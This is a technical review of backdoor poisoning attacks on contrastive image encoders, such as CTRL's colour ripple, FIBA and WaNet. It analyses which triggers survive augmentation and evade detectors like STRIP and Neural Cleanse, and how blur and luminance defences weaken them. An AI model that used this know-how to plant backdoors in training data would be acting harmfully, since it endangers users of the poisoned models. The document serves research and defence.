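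The conference version adds a comparison with FTrojan, CTRL's supervised forerunner. Filtering cut FTrojan's success rate from 99.90% to 5.4%, but reduced that of FIBA, another frequency-based attack, only from 81.41% to 76.70%. The comparison with FIBA is weak, however, because clean accuracy after filtering was 82% for the FIBA network and about 57% for the other two, which suggests that the filtering or the training was not equivalent. Yue and colleagues mention differences in data preprocessing.

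Resistance to filtering also matters before training, because images collected from the web have often been compressed. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) argues that low-frequency triggers survive JPEG compression better because compression discards more of the high frequencies.

### Visibility to people and to software

Yue and colleagues call their trigger invisible and support this with two image-similarity scores. The first is PSNR, the score from the FTrojan tests:

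$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared change in pixel value, and a fall of 6 decibels means that the typical change has doubled.

The second score, structural similarity (SSIM), compares small windows of the two images, $x$ and $y$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

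Here $\mu$ is a window's average value, $\sigma^2$ its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places in both windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable. Identical images score 1. Stripes lower the score more on a smooth sky than on busy foliage, and in this respect the score matches human vision better than PSNR does.

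The chosen trigger scored 24.11 decibels and 0.9024 on CIFAR-10, and 26.94 decibels and 0.9044 on STL-10. The next table compares the CIFAR-10 scores with those of other triggers. SIG adds a sinusoidal brightness pattern, Blend mixes a pattern into the whole image, and REFOOL imitates reflections. The pixel changes are root-mean-square values calculated from PSNR, and the values in the CTRL rows are calculated from the size of CTRL's trigger.

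| Trigger | PSNR | Typical pixel change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, training images | 38.1 | 3.2 levels | not calculated |
| CTRL, usual test strength | 32.1 | 6.4 levels | not calculated |
| Yue and colleagues, finest frequencies | 31.2 | 7.0 levels | 0.953 |
| SIG | 25.1 | 14 levels | 0.899 |
| Yue and colleagues, chosen frequencies | 24.1 | 16 levels | 0.902 |
| CTRL, strongest test setting | 24.1 | 16 levels | not calculated |
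| Blend | 19.2 | 28 levels | 0.792 |
| REFOOL | 16.6 | 38 levels | 0.770 |

The trigger Yue and colleagues chose changes pixels as much as CTRL's strongest test setting, which reached 99%. But CTRL uses that strength only at test time, while Yue and colleagues use it in the training images, which a reviewer might inspect. Their stripes are probably also easier to see at the same PSNR, because they are wider and partly in the brightness channel.

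The SSIM of 0.9024 largely reflects a design choice, because the 2023 search strengthens the trigger until SSIM approaches 0.9, which Yue and colleagues regard as good stealth. They report no test with human viewers. They called their trigger superior to existing ones in the 2022 version, but described SIG as similar in the 2023 version. SIG has a slightly better PSNR and reached 95.76% in supervised training, compared with 95.56% for their trigger.

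Software may find such patterns even when people don't. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* reports a detector that recognised existing triggers 98.5% of the time from their high-frequency traces, without knowledge of the attack or the model. A lower-frequency trigger might avoid that detector, but a defender could still look for its fixed target values by counting coefficient values across the collection at the original image size. The poisoned images should form a spike at each target value. Yue and colleagues concede that anomaly detection on the frequency data might work, but they did not test it.

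They did test several general defences on contrastive encoders. STRIP, which lays other images over an input and checks whether the prediction changes, missed 97% of the triggered images. After fine-pruning, which removes apparently inactive parts of the network and then retrains it, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that sends every image to one class, and flags a class when its anomaly score exceeds 2. The 2022 version reports no score above 2, whereas the 2023 version reports three. Those three scores would have given a defender reason to suspect the encoder, but they were all for the wrong classes.

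### Whether low or high frequencies are easier to learn

Yue and colleagues conclude that networks learn high-frequency triggers more easily. Li and colleagues say the opposite about CTRL, but they offer it as an intuition and do not vary the frequency.

The supervised evidence favours Yue and colleagues. Their finest trigger changed pixels less than half as much as the chosen trigger, yet had a higher success rate. The coarsest trigger changed pixels the most and had the lowest success rate. These results agree with the supervised FTrojan tests.

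The 2022 version also cites research showing that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. This seems to contradict its own result, but "frequency" in that research refers to how sharply a network's output changes as its input changes, not to the width of stripes in an image. *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* (Rao, Wang and Liu, 2024) addresses triggers more directly. It finds that a network learns to recognise new poisoned images by memorising how the trigger's changes are distributed across frequencies.

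Replacing coefficients, rather than adding to them, may help a coarse trigger stand out from ordinary image content. If an attacker adds 65 to a coefficient that varies widely between images, the total varies just as widely. Setting the coefficient to 65 removes that variation, so the stripes have the same strength in every poisoned image. Yue and colleagues give a different reason for using a fixed value, and they did not compare it with adding a fixed amount.

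Contrastive training could reverse the supervised ranking, because stretching a small crop leaves (0,10) with about 92% of its strength but (31,0) with only 43%. Li and colleagues' intuition would then hold for contrastive encoders. Neither group tested this by training contrastive encoders on triggers of different frequencies.

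## Invisible triggers that fail under contrastive training

Triggers that are invisible or work through an image's frequencies can have no effect on a contrastive encoder. FIBA, an attack that edits low frequencies, succeeded on 99.5% of images in supervised training but did no better than chance on contrastive encoders. Slight warping, another reliable trigger in supervised learning, failed in two separate studies. One explanation is that the encoder learns to ignore changes that resemble the augmentations used in its training. However, the theorem behind this explanation is weaker than it appears, and tests from 2026 found exceptions.

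### FIBA borrows the amplitudes of another picture

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, introduced a trigger for medical images. It uses the Fourier transform, which, like the DCT, describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. The attacker chooses one photograph as the trigger picture and mixes its low-frequency amplitudes into every poisoned image. For an image $x$ and a trigger picture $t$, the new amplitude of each low-frequency wave is

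$$A' = (1-\alpha)\,A_x + \alpha\,A_t$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ was 0.15 for photographs of skin. The image keeps its own phases, so the objects in it stay in place.

On ISIC-2019, a set of 25,331 skin photographs in eight classes, the attack succeeded on 99.53% of triggered test images and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images and relabelled them as the target class.

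Satpathy and colleagues tried the same trigger on contrastive encoders, poisoning 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and 0.4% of the CIFAR-100 images. The success rate was at chance level on both datasets, at 9.9% and 0.9% with SimCLR and 10.1% and 0.8% with BYOL. In the same set-up, a patch succeeded on 17% to 23% of images and CTRL's colour ripple on 84% to 96%.

### What poisoned images need to have in common

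Satpathy and colleagues attribute the failure to variance. They think an encoder learns a trigger because it hardly varies between images, but FIBA's residue, the difference between a poisoned image and its clean original, changes from image to image. In their account, the poisoned images therefore don't form a cluster that overlaps with the target class.

The formula for FIBA shows where this variation comes from. In complex notation, the attack adds the following to each low-frequency component:

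$$\alpha\,(A_t - A_x)\,e^{i\varphi_x}$$

The trigger picture supplies only the amplitude $A_t$. The image supplies the amplitude $A_x$ and the phase $\varphi_x$, so even the positions of the added waves differ between images.

A varying residue does not by itself explain the failure, because the trigger of Yue and colleagues also changes each image by a different amount and worked well on SimCLR. That trigger sets its coefficients to the same values in every poisoned image. FIBA, with a blend ratio of 0.15, leaves 85% of the natural spread in each amplitude, so two poisoned images are only slightly more alike than two clean ones. Success seems to depend more on what the poisoned images have in common than on whether the attacker made the same change to each.

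Supervised training can cope with FIBA's variation because the false labels mark which images belong together. To keep other photographs from setting off the backdoor, Feng and colleagues also added training images blended with those photographs and labelled them correctly. The network then had to distinguish the trigger picture's amplitudes from those of the other photographs. Contrastive training provides neither the false labels nor the correct ones.

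FIBA differs from CTRL in other ways that could explain its failure. It alters brightness as well as colour and works at much lower frequencies. With Feng and colleagues' settings, it would change only waves with up to three cycles across a 32-pixel image, whereas the coarser of CTRL's two patterns has seven and a half.

It also resembles a change of contrast, which multiplies the amplitudes of all the waves by one factor. FIBA multiplies each low-frequency amplitude by

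$$0.85 + 0.15\,\frac{A_t}{A_x}$$

This factor stays within contrast jitter's range of 0.6 to 1.4 unless the trigger picture's amplitude is more than 3.7 times the image's own. FIBA uses a different factor for each wave, so it does not exactly reproduce contrast jitter, but the encoder has learned to tolerate changes of about this size. Satpathy and colleagues' experiment cannot separate this cause from variance. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that FIBA fails because its trigger does not withstand augmentation.

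### Warping, colour filters and hidden messages

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (final version 2025) tested three other kinds of trigger that work in supervised learning. WaNet bends the image slightly, the Instagram filters Kelvin and Xpro2 recolour it, and ISSBA hides a message in it as a faint pattern. The filters are hard to call invisible, since the paper's PSNR scores imply that they change a typical pixel by 32 to 40 levels, compared with about 6 for CTRL.

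In these tests, the attacker controlled the training, unlike in a poisoning attack. The tests used BadEncoder, which retrains a clean, already trained encoder to pull the features of triggered images directly towards those of target-class images, while keeping the features of clean images where they were.

*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) later repeated part of the comparison, also following BadEncoder's procedure. The table gives the average success rate in each study, with the range across pairs of training and test datasets in brackets.

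| Trigger | 2025 tests | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Warping (WaNet) | 10.9% (5.2–18.0%) | 11.4% (4.0–16.4%) |
| Colour filter (Kelvin) | 25.9% (1.2–73.0%) | not tested |
| Colour filter (Xpro2) | 21.5% (5.9–42.4%) | not tested |
| Hidden message | 11.0% (5.1–18.0%), ISSBA | 55.5% (34.8–80.2%), GhostEncoder |
| Colour ripple (CTRL) | 29.3% (3.3–98.0%) | 53.8% (41.3–65.6%) |
| Visible patch | 96.9% (96.1–98.4%) | not tested |

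Warping failed both times. In the 2025 tests, WaNet on CIFAR-10 encoders and ISSBA on an ImageNet encoder both had success rates of about 10% on STL-10, 5% on traffic signs and 18% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The classifiers probably choose the target class this often even without the trigger, since the classes in the last two datasets are unequal in size. ISSBA also lowered the encoder's accuracy on clean traffic signs from 80% to 66%.

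The 2026 results show that an attacker who controls training can make a hidden, varying trigger work. Like ISSBA, GhostEncoder uses steganography and adapts its trigger to each image, but it worked on more than a third of the images with every pair of datasets. The two attacks are different, so this result does not overturn the earlier one for ISSBA.

The results for CTRL are harder to reconcile. Its trigger succeeded on 8.7% of images in the 2025 tests and 62.3% in the 2026 tests, both with an encoder trained on STL-10 and a classifier for CIFAR-10. Both studies used SimCLR and ResNet-18, so the difference probably comes from how they adapted the trigger to BadEncoder.

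Failure under BadEncoder also doesn't reliably predict failure under poisoning. CTRL averaged 29% in the 2025 tests but reached 62% to 85% on CIFAR-10 when Li and colleagues used it as a poison. The visible patch reached 97% under a variant of BadEncoder but 33% to 53% as a randomly placed poison on CIFAR-10. The tests therefore don't show that warping or colour filters would fail as poisons, though they also provide no evidence that these triggers would succeed.

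### The theorem about augmentations

According to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, a trigger fails when it changes an image in much the same way as an augmentation does, because the encoder has already learned to ignore that kind of change.

A theorem states this for an ideal case. Let $S$ be the set of augmentations used in training, and call an encoder $F$ perfectly trained if

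$$F(A_1(x)) = F(A_2(x)) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and all } A_1, A_2 \text{ in } S$$

By the theorem, no trigger in $S$ can act as a backdoor in such an encoder. If the trigger $T$ is in $S$, then $F(T(x))$ equals $F(A(x))$ for every other augmentation $A$. One of these augmentations keeps the whole image and its original colours, so an image of a dog has the same features with or without the trigger, and any classifier that uses those features gives both versions the same label.

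The logic is sound, but with the usual cropping a perfectly trained encoder would be useless. For example, a 32 by 32 pixel picture could contain a 15 by 15 block copied from a dog picture of the same size in one corner, and a matching block from a truck picture in the opposite corner. Each block covers 22% of the area, so the usual recipe allows a crop that contains exactly that block. Cropping the combined picture to the dog block gives the same view as cropping the dog picture, so the two pictures must have the same features. The same is true of the truck picture, so the dog and truck pictures must also have the same features. This argument applies to any two pictures, so the encoder collapses to giving every picture the same features, and no trigger can mislead it.

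Requiring perfect invariance only on the training images would avoid the collapse. But the theorem would then not apply to new images with the trigger, which are the ones that matter to an attacker.

The proof also assumes that the encoder is still perfectly invariant after the attack. BadEncoder changes the encoder's weights, so the theorem does not rule out the attack used in the paper's experiments.

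None of the triggers in the table is exactly an augmentation either. To explain why they fail, the paper suggests that a real encoder learns to ignore a wider set of changes, including most slight, invisible ones. This is a conjecture, and CTRL's success as a poison is evidence against its broadest form.

The failures only loosely fit the paper's explanation, which is that the triggers resemble two augmentations, greyscale conversion and colour jitter. That description suits the colour filters best, yet they succeeded about twice as often as warping and ISSBA. Warping moves pixels without recolouring them, so it is closer to cropping and stretching. ISSBA hides a message in the image, which no standard augmentation does.

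The most direct evidence comes from a test on SimCLR features, in which a classifier struggled to tell WaNet images from augmented ones and the two groups overlapped in a two-dimensional map. Wang and colleagues found the same overlap in a similar test on CTRL, even though CTRL succeeded on 41% to 66% of images in their comparison. Overlap with augmented images therefore does not reliably predict failure. It can also occur when an attack succeeds, because a working backdoor moves triggered images close to target-class images and their augmented copies.

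A better test of the explanation would be to poison the training data with a colour filter, then train encoders with and without colour jitter. If jitter teaches the encoder to ignore the filter, the attack should work better on the encoder trained without jitter.

### How a colour ripple can meet both requirements

Even if the theorem is weak, the idea behind it separates two requirements for a trigger. The trigger has to survive augmentation often enough to appear in both views, and it must not resemble a change that augmentation makes. A patch fixed in the corner fails the first requirement because most crops remove it, although it meets the second because no standard augmentation adds a patch. A slight colour tint over the whole image meets only the first. It remains in every crop, but colour jitter adds similar tints at random, so training tends to make the encoder ignore them.

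Later work on clustering supports the first requirement but does not test the second. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* gives stability under cropping, flipping and colour changes as one criterion for a trigger, and ease of learning as another. Its experiments used visible patches, which don't resemble any of those augmentations.

A chrominance ripple meets the second requirement, even though jitter and greyscale conversion both act on colour. Each of them applies a single rule to the whole image, so two pixels that start with the same colour also end with the same colour. A ripple gives those two pixels different colours depending on their position. On a plain grey wall, CTRL's trigger appears as faint magenta and green tints. No combination of cropping, flipping, jitter and greyscale conversion can add such a pattern to the wall, and jitter can only change it to another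 plain colour.

Li and colleagues' experiments fit this reasoning. Removing jitter sharply reduced the attack's success rate with all three training methods, whereas it should have helped the attack if jitter taught the encoder to ignore the ripple.

Greyscale conversion is a more serious obstacle because it erases the ripple. Suppose that greyscale conversion, $G$, turns the triggered image $x_*$ and the clean image $x$ into the same grey picture. A perfectly trained encoder would then satisfy

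$$F(x_*) = F(G(x_*)) = F(G(x)) = F(x)$$

and the trigger would have no effect. Perfect invariance therefore excludes far more than triggers that imitate an augmentation. It excludes every trigger that some augmentation can remove, including CTRL's ripple and any patch that a crop can leave out.

Both of these work on real encoders, but their effect depends on how often augmentation removes the trigger. Greyscale conversion leaves the ripple in both views of 64% of pairs, so the ripple meets the first requirement only in those pairs, and the encoder does not become fully invariant to greyscale. Satpathy and colleagues used CTRL to poison a SimCLR encoder, which placed 83.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images in the target class when they were in colour, but only 10.4% after their colour was removed.

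## Training with blur and classifying without colour

Adding blur to the training augmentations cut CTRL's success rate by more than half in every test that Satpathy and colleagues ran in 2024, and clean accuracy rose. But the attack still succeeded on 15% to 41% of images. Removing colour from images just before classification brought the success rate down to chance on CIFAR-10 without retraining, but this only works against a trigger that doesn't change brightness.

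### Adding blur to the recipe

The defender in these experiments controls the training but doesn't need a set of known clean images. Satpathy and colleagues kept the four usual augmentations and added Gaussian blur of random strength to randomly chosen views. The paper doesn't give the probability of blurring, the kernel size or the range of strengths.

They trained each encoder for 800 epochs with CTRL's trigger on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images or 0.4% of the CIFAR-100 images. The lower rate on CIFAR-100 leaves 300 of the target class's 500 images clean. They classified test images by their nearest neighbours in feature space.

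| Method | Dataset | Success rate, no blur | Success rate, blur | Clean accuracy, no blur | Clean accuracy, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | 83.62% | 35.54% | 84.96% | 89.38% |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-100 | 95.50% | 38.98% | 49.76% | 56.24% |
| BYOL | CIFAR-10 | 91.31% | 19.22% | 86.36% | 90.45% |
| BYOL | CIFAR-100 | 92.93% | 14.96% | 51.71% | 59.36% |
| SimSiam | CIFAR-10 | 59.36% | 15.51% | 85.34% | 89.32% |
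| SimSiam | CIFAR-100 | 86.76% | 40.63% | 55.08% | 60.34% |

Satpathy and colleagues report that the attack's success rate fell by 60% to 85%. Those are relative reductions, and three of the six results are below 60%, the lowest being 53% for SimSiam on CIFAR-100. In absolute terms, the success rate fell by 44 to 78 percentage points.

Training with blur raised clean accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Blur improved unpoisoned encoders by about the same amount, so the gain does not come from removing the backdoor. Satpathy and colleagues suggest that blur makes the encoder rely on a picture's overall structure instead of its fine detail. The accuracy gain makes blur a much more attractive defence than leaving out cropping or colour jitter, which also weakened CTRL but lowered accuracy.

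The success rate fell in all six tests, but Satpathy and colleagues used one target class and two datasets of very small images, so the size of the effect in other settings is uncertain. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared six poisoning attacks in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* and rated CTRL highly sensitive to both the dataset and the training method.

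### How blur weakens the backdoor

Blur can erase the ripple from some views, so fewer pairs have it in both views. It can also create pairs in which only one view has the ripple, and the encoder matches those views best when its output does not depend on the ripple.

Suppose the program blurs each view with probability 0.5 and converts it to greyscale with probability 0.2, and that blur removes the ripple completely. A view then keeps the ripple only if it is neither blurred nor converted, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

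| Ripple present in | Without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| Both views | 64% of pairs | 16% of pairs |
| One view | 32% | 48% |
| Neither view | 4% | 36% |

Without blur, twice as many pairs have the ripple in both views as in only one, but with blur, three times as many have it in only one view as in both. The earlier experiment with a patch in only one view suggests that one-view pairs contribute little to a backdoor, though nobody has repeated it with a colour ripple.

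Satpathy and colleagues attribute the effect to the variance that random blur adds to the trigger, but their patch results give some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Random blur also changes how a patch looks, yet it hardly affected the patch attack on CIFAR-10, where the success rate went from 17.3% to 17.4% with SimCLR and from 17.6% to 16.4% with BYOL. On CIFAR-100, the success rate fell by about four points with each method.

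A patch usually has broader areas of colour than CTRL's ripple, so blur removes less of it. The result fits an explanation based on lost strength, but it doesn't rule out one based on variance, because a patch that loses less to blur also varies less.

### Why some attacks still succeed

No experiment has examined why the attack sometimes survives training with blur. The following explanation is reasoning from how the augmentations work.

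Tight crops probably protect the ripple, because stretching them widens the waves before the blur reaches them. For the coarser of CTRL's two patterns, (15,15), a full Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ leaves 11% of the strength in an uncropped view. Averaged over the usual range of crop sizes, the figure is 31%, and about 15% of blurred views keep more than half. (These figures leave out the strength that the stretching itself removes.)

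Random strength also means that some blurs are weak. At $\sigma = 0.5$, even an uncropped view keeps 58% of the pattern. Many blurred views would therefore still contain a faint ripple, which the encoder could use to match the views. Colour jitter already makes the ripple several times stronger or weaker, so the encoder has to cope with differences in strength.

The defender blurs images only during training, so the trigger in a test image reaches the encoder at full strength. By default, CTRL also doubles the trigger's magnitude at test time. An encoder that has learned only a weak response to the trigger may therefore still place some images that contain it in the target class.

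Blur should also be less effective against wider stripes, such as those of Yue and colleagues. Satpathy and colleagues tested one low-frequency trigger, FIBA, but it failed even without blur, so the test doesn't show whether the defence works against such triggers.

### Classifying from luminance

The second defence works on an encoder that already contains the backdoor. Before classifying an image, the defender computes its luminance and copies it into the red, green and blue channels. The encoder then receives a grey picture without the colour ripple.

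| Method | Dataset | Success rate, colour | Success rate, luminance | Clean accuracy, colour | Clean accuracy, luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | 83.62% | 10.36% | 84.96% | 83.94% |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-100 | 95.50% | 3.22% | 49.76% | 47.19% |
| BYOL | CIFAR-10 | 91.31% | 11.13% | 86.36% | 85.11% |
| BYOL | CIFAR-100 | 92.93% | 2.98% | 51.71% | 48.97% |

The defence lowered clean accuracy by one to three points. The drop is probably small because the training recipe turns a fifth of all views grey, so the encoder has learned to recognise objects without colour. Accuracy would fall further on a task that depends on colour, such as judging whether fruit is ripe.

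Satpathy and colleagues describe the remaining success as indistinguishable from chance. That is true on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, but the rates on CIFAR-100 are about three times the expected 1%. Part of the trigger could have survived, or the classifier could favour the target class for grey pictures in general. The paper doesn't report how often the classifier chose that class for grey pictures without the trigger.

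When Satpathy and colleagues gave the encoder the Y, U and V channels instead of red, green and blue, the success rate rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. They attribute the increase to the trigger being more pronounced in the two colour channels, U and V.

### Why other measures of brightness work less well

CTRL's trigger survives most ways of reducing a colour picture to a single brightness channel. Satpathy and colleagues repeated the test with the value channel of the HSV colour space and the lightness channels of HSL and LAB. The table gives the success rates.

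| Method and dataset | Colour | HSV value | HSL lightness | LAB lightness | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 83.6% | 91.0% | 95.3% | 59.2% | 10.4% |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.6% | 69.1% | 3.2% |
| BYOL, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 83.0% | 93.0% | 62.8% | 11.1% |
| BYOL, CIFAR-100 | 92.9% | 87.7% | 92.1% | 58.7% | 3.0% |

Most of this follows from how the channels are defined. Suppose the ripple raises Cb and Cr by the same small amount $d$ at some pixel. With the older, more common conversion, red rises by $1.402d$, blue rises by $1.772d$ and green falls by $1.058d$. Luminance stays constant only because its weights make these changes cancel.

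HSV value is the largest of the three colour values. In a blue sky, the largest is the blue value, so the grey picture contains a ripple of $1.77d$. HSL lightness is the average of the largest and smallest values. In the same sky these are blue and red, which rise and fall together, so the ripple is about $1.59d$. The lightness ripple is the same on brown and orange surfaces, where red is the largest value and blue the smallest. In each case, the colour ripple becomes a brightness ripple stronger than the original change in either chrominance channel.

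LAB lightness follows human perception more closely, and it helped. Satpathy and colleagues saw no appreciable decrease, but the success rate fell by 24 to 34 points.

Luminance itself depends on the weights. Applied to CTRL's ripple, those printed in the paper leave

$$0.2126\,(1.402d) - 0.7152\,(1.058d) + 0.0722\,(1.772d) \approx -0.33d$$

At CTRL's usual test strength, where each pattern changes Cb and Cr by up to 6.3 levels, this is a brightness ripple of about 2 levels. With the older weights, there is practically no ripple.

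The LAB result makes it doubtful that the experiment used the weights in the paper. On a grey surface, LAB lightness also leaves a ripple of about a third of $d$, and the attack still succeeded 59% of the time with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. If the luminance test had left a similar ripple, its success rate should have been higher than 10%. The program probably used the older weights, which are the default in many image libraries and would match the attacker's conversion. If so, a defender who followed the printed formula might get much less protection than the table suggests.

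### Triggers in the brightness channel

The HSV and HSL results also show that the encoder recognises the ripple as a pattern of light and dark, even though the poisoned training images contained it almost entirely in colour. Luminance classification therefore works by removing the pattern, without making the encoder any less sensitive to it.

Classifying images by luminance alone would fail against a trigger in the luminance channel. Satpathy and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will leave luminance nearly untouched. The trigger of Yue and colleagues does not fit this assumption, because its stripes are partly in luminance. The stripes would remain in the greyscale image, as would a visible patch. Satpathy and colleagues tested luminance classification only on CTRL.

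They recommend using both defences together but report no results for the combination. Against a brightness trigger, the combination would protect no better than blur alone.

### Adding noise to the training images

Li and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise to the training images. CTRL's success rate stayed high at noise levels up to 16/255. At 25/255 it dropped to 16%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

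The attack survived noise of 16 levels even though the trigger changes a typical pixel in the training images by only 3.2, probably because the noise spreads evenly over all frequencies while the trigger is confined to two. Taking red, green and blue together, CTRL adds about 125 to the DCT coefficients at each of its frequencies. If the quoted noise level is a standard deviation, noise at 16/255 typically changes the same combination of coefficients by 16, about an eighth as much. At 25/255 the trigger is still five times as strong as the noise at its own frequencies. An ideal detector could easily find the trigger in an uncropped image, so the drop to 16% suggests that the encoder is a much poorer detector.

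Li and colleagues say that defenders can't tell how much noise to add, because they don't know how strong the trigger is. Blur has a similar problem, because its effect depends on the trigger's frequency. But too much noise lowers accuracy, whereas blur improved it at the settings Satpathy and colleagues used. Satpathy and colleagues mention that noise also made training more robust in their preliminary tests.

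### Blur and solarization in current recipes

CTRL's main experiments left out blur, but many developers already train with it for reasons unrelated to security. For example, blur is one of the augmentations used in DINO, a widely used method that trains one network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) applies DINO's ImageNet augmentations, including colour jitter and Gaussian blur, to street-view photographs.

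The amount of blur varies so much between recipes that its presence alone means little. *Escaping The Big Data Paradigm in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) blurs each view with probability 0.3, using a 9 by 9 kernel and a $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 2, so 49% of pairs have no blur in either view. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) uses DINO with a blur probability of only 0.01, which leaves 98% of pairs without blur and would offer almost no protection against a fine pattern.

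Picture size also affects whether the pattern survives blurring. The street-view photographs are 640 by 440 pixels, and the program resizes the larger crops to 224 by 224 and the smaller ones to 96 by 96. By calculation, even the smallest crop is larger than its resized view, so resizing shrinks the pattern rather than stretching it. A wave 4.3 pixels long, like the coarser of CTRL's patterns, would become at most 2.9 pixels long in the 224-pixel views. A blur with $\sigma = 1$ would then leave less than 1% of the pattern. Tight crops protect the pattern from blur on CIFAR pictures, but they would not do so here.

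Some recipes also include solarization, which the cell-segmentation recipe applies with probability 0.1. *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) adapts DINO's successor, DINOv2, to medical scans and lists solarization, blur, greyscale and colour jitter among the usual augmentations for colour images.

Solarization probably damages a repeating pattern less than blur does. Where it inverts all three colour values, it swaps the ripple's magenta and green tints but keeps their wavelength and strength. Where it inverts only one or two, it turns part of the colour ripple into a brightness ripple, which a later conversion to greyscale would not remove.

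## Why later papers measure different success rates for the same trigger

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested the CTRL attack on encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and measured success rates of 24% to 35%. Li and colleagues had reported 62% to 85%. Both groups poisoned 1% of the images and listed the same four augmentations. Later measurements range from 0.1% to 96% across datasets and training methods.

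Blur accounts for the lowest of these results. The gap between the two CIFAR-10 experiments might be due to the strength of the trigger at test time, which Sun and colleagues don't report. Blur, the length of training and the type of classifier probably don't explain that gap.

### The measurements side by side

The table compares the original CIFAR-10 result with later ones from Sun and colleagues and from *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (*Noisy Alignment* for short). All the augmentation recipes crop, flip, jitter colour and sometimes remove it, so the table lists only whether they also blur. The last two columns give percentages for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, in that order.

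| Source and dataset | Image width | Blur | Epochs | Poisoning rate | Test magnitude | Clean accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 32 | no | 500 (BYOL) | 1% | 100 | 80.5 / 82.2 / 82.0 | 85.3 / 61.9 / 74.9 |
| Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 32 | no | 800 (SimCLR) | 1% | not stated | 89.8 / 91.3 / 90.3 | 32.2 / 23.9 / 34.8 |
| *Noisy Alignment*, CIFAR-10 | 32 | no | 300 | probably 5% | not stated | 69.1 / 82.3 / 70.4 | 81.1 / 67.9 / 68.5 |
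| *Noisy Alignment*, CIFAR-10 | 32 | yes | 300 | probably 5% | not stated | 72.4 / 84.1 / 72.9 | 22.0 / 13.4 / 13.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 32 | no | not stated | 1% | not stated | 61.2 / 62.3 / 61.3 | 53.5 / 85.7 / 65.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | not stated | no | not stated | 1% | not stated | 71.1 / 76.9 / 73.7 | 46.6 / 43.2 / 35.6 |
| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | not stated | yes | not stated | 1% | not stated | SimSiam only: 71.0 | SimSiam only: 1.0 |
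| *Noisy Alignment*, ImageNet-100 | not stated | yes | 300 | 0.5% | not stated | 69.2 / 76.3 / 65.6 | 0.1 / 4.7 / 0.1 |

The CIFAR-10 poisoning rate in *Noisy Alignment* is probably 5%, not the 0.5% that the paper gives for both datasets. The paper also reports about 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, which is 5% of the 50,000 total. That count is half of the target class, as are the 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, and another experiment in the paper also poisons half of each target class. If the count is right, the unblurred CIFAR-10 encoders trained on five times as many poisoned images as Li and colleagues used, and the average success rate was about the same.

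Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, measured a success rate of 63.6% for CTRL on CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions. They trained an existing CLIP model for ten epochs on 50,000 image-caption pairs, 500 of them poisoned with "banana" as the target, and classified the test images by comparing them with descriptions of the classes. The captions give the encoder information about what the pictures show, much as labels would, and the trigger doesn't have to survive in a second view of the image. Because of these differences, the result can't confirm or contradict the figures for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam and doesn't belong in the table.

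### The gap is largely a CIFAR-10 gap

Averaging the three training methods shows where the two groups disagree.

| Dataset | Share of target class with the trigger | Li and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one tenth | 74% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | the whole class | 65% | 68% |
| ImageNet-100 | about the whole class | 33% | 42% |

The averages obscure large changes for individual methods. On CIFAR-100, the success rate rose from 42% to 86% for BYOL but fell from 84% to 65% for SimSiam. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the rates for all three methods moved in the same direction.

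A possible reason is that most of the target class stays clean only on CIFAR-10. There, the encoder can learn what a truck looks like without the trigger, so small changes in the recipe could determine whether it also uses the trigger. When every picture of a class has the trigger, the encoder has less opportunity to learn the class without it. This is a conjecture from three datasets that also differ in other ways. Varying the share of the class that carries the trigger, under both groups' recipes, could test it.

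### Whether better encoders resist the trigger

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the training program. Their CIFAR-10 encoders reached about 90% clean accuracy, compared with about 80% in the original, and they note that a well-trained SimCLR encoder should reach 90.6%. They argue that their lower success rates are more realistic because a victim would prefer the more accurate encoder.

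On ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues' encoders had clean accuracy 29 to 34 points higher than the original encoders, yet CTRL succeeded more often with SimCLR and BYOL and only slightly less often with SimSiam. These results are evidence against a general link between clean accuracy and resistance to the attack.

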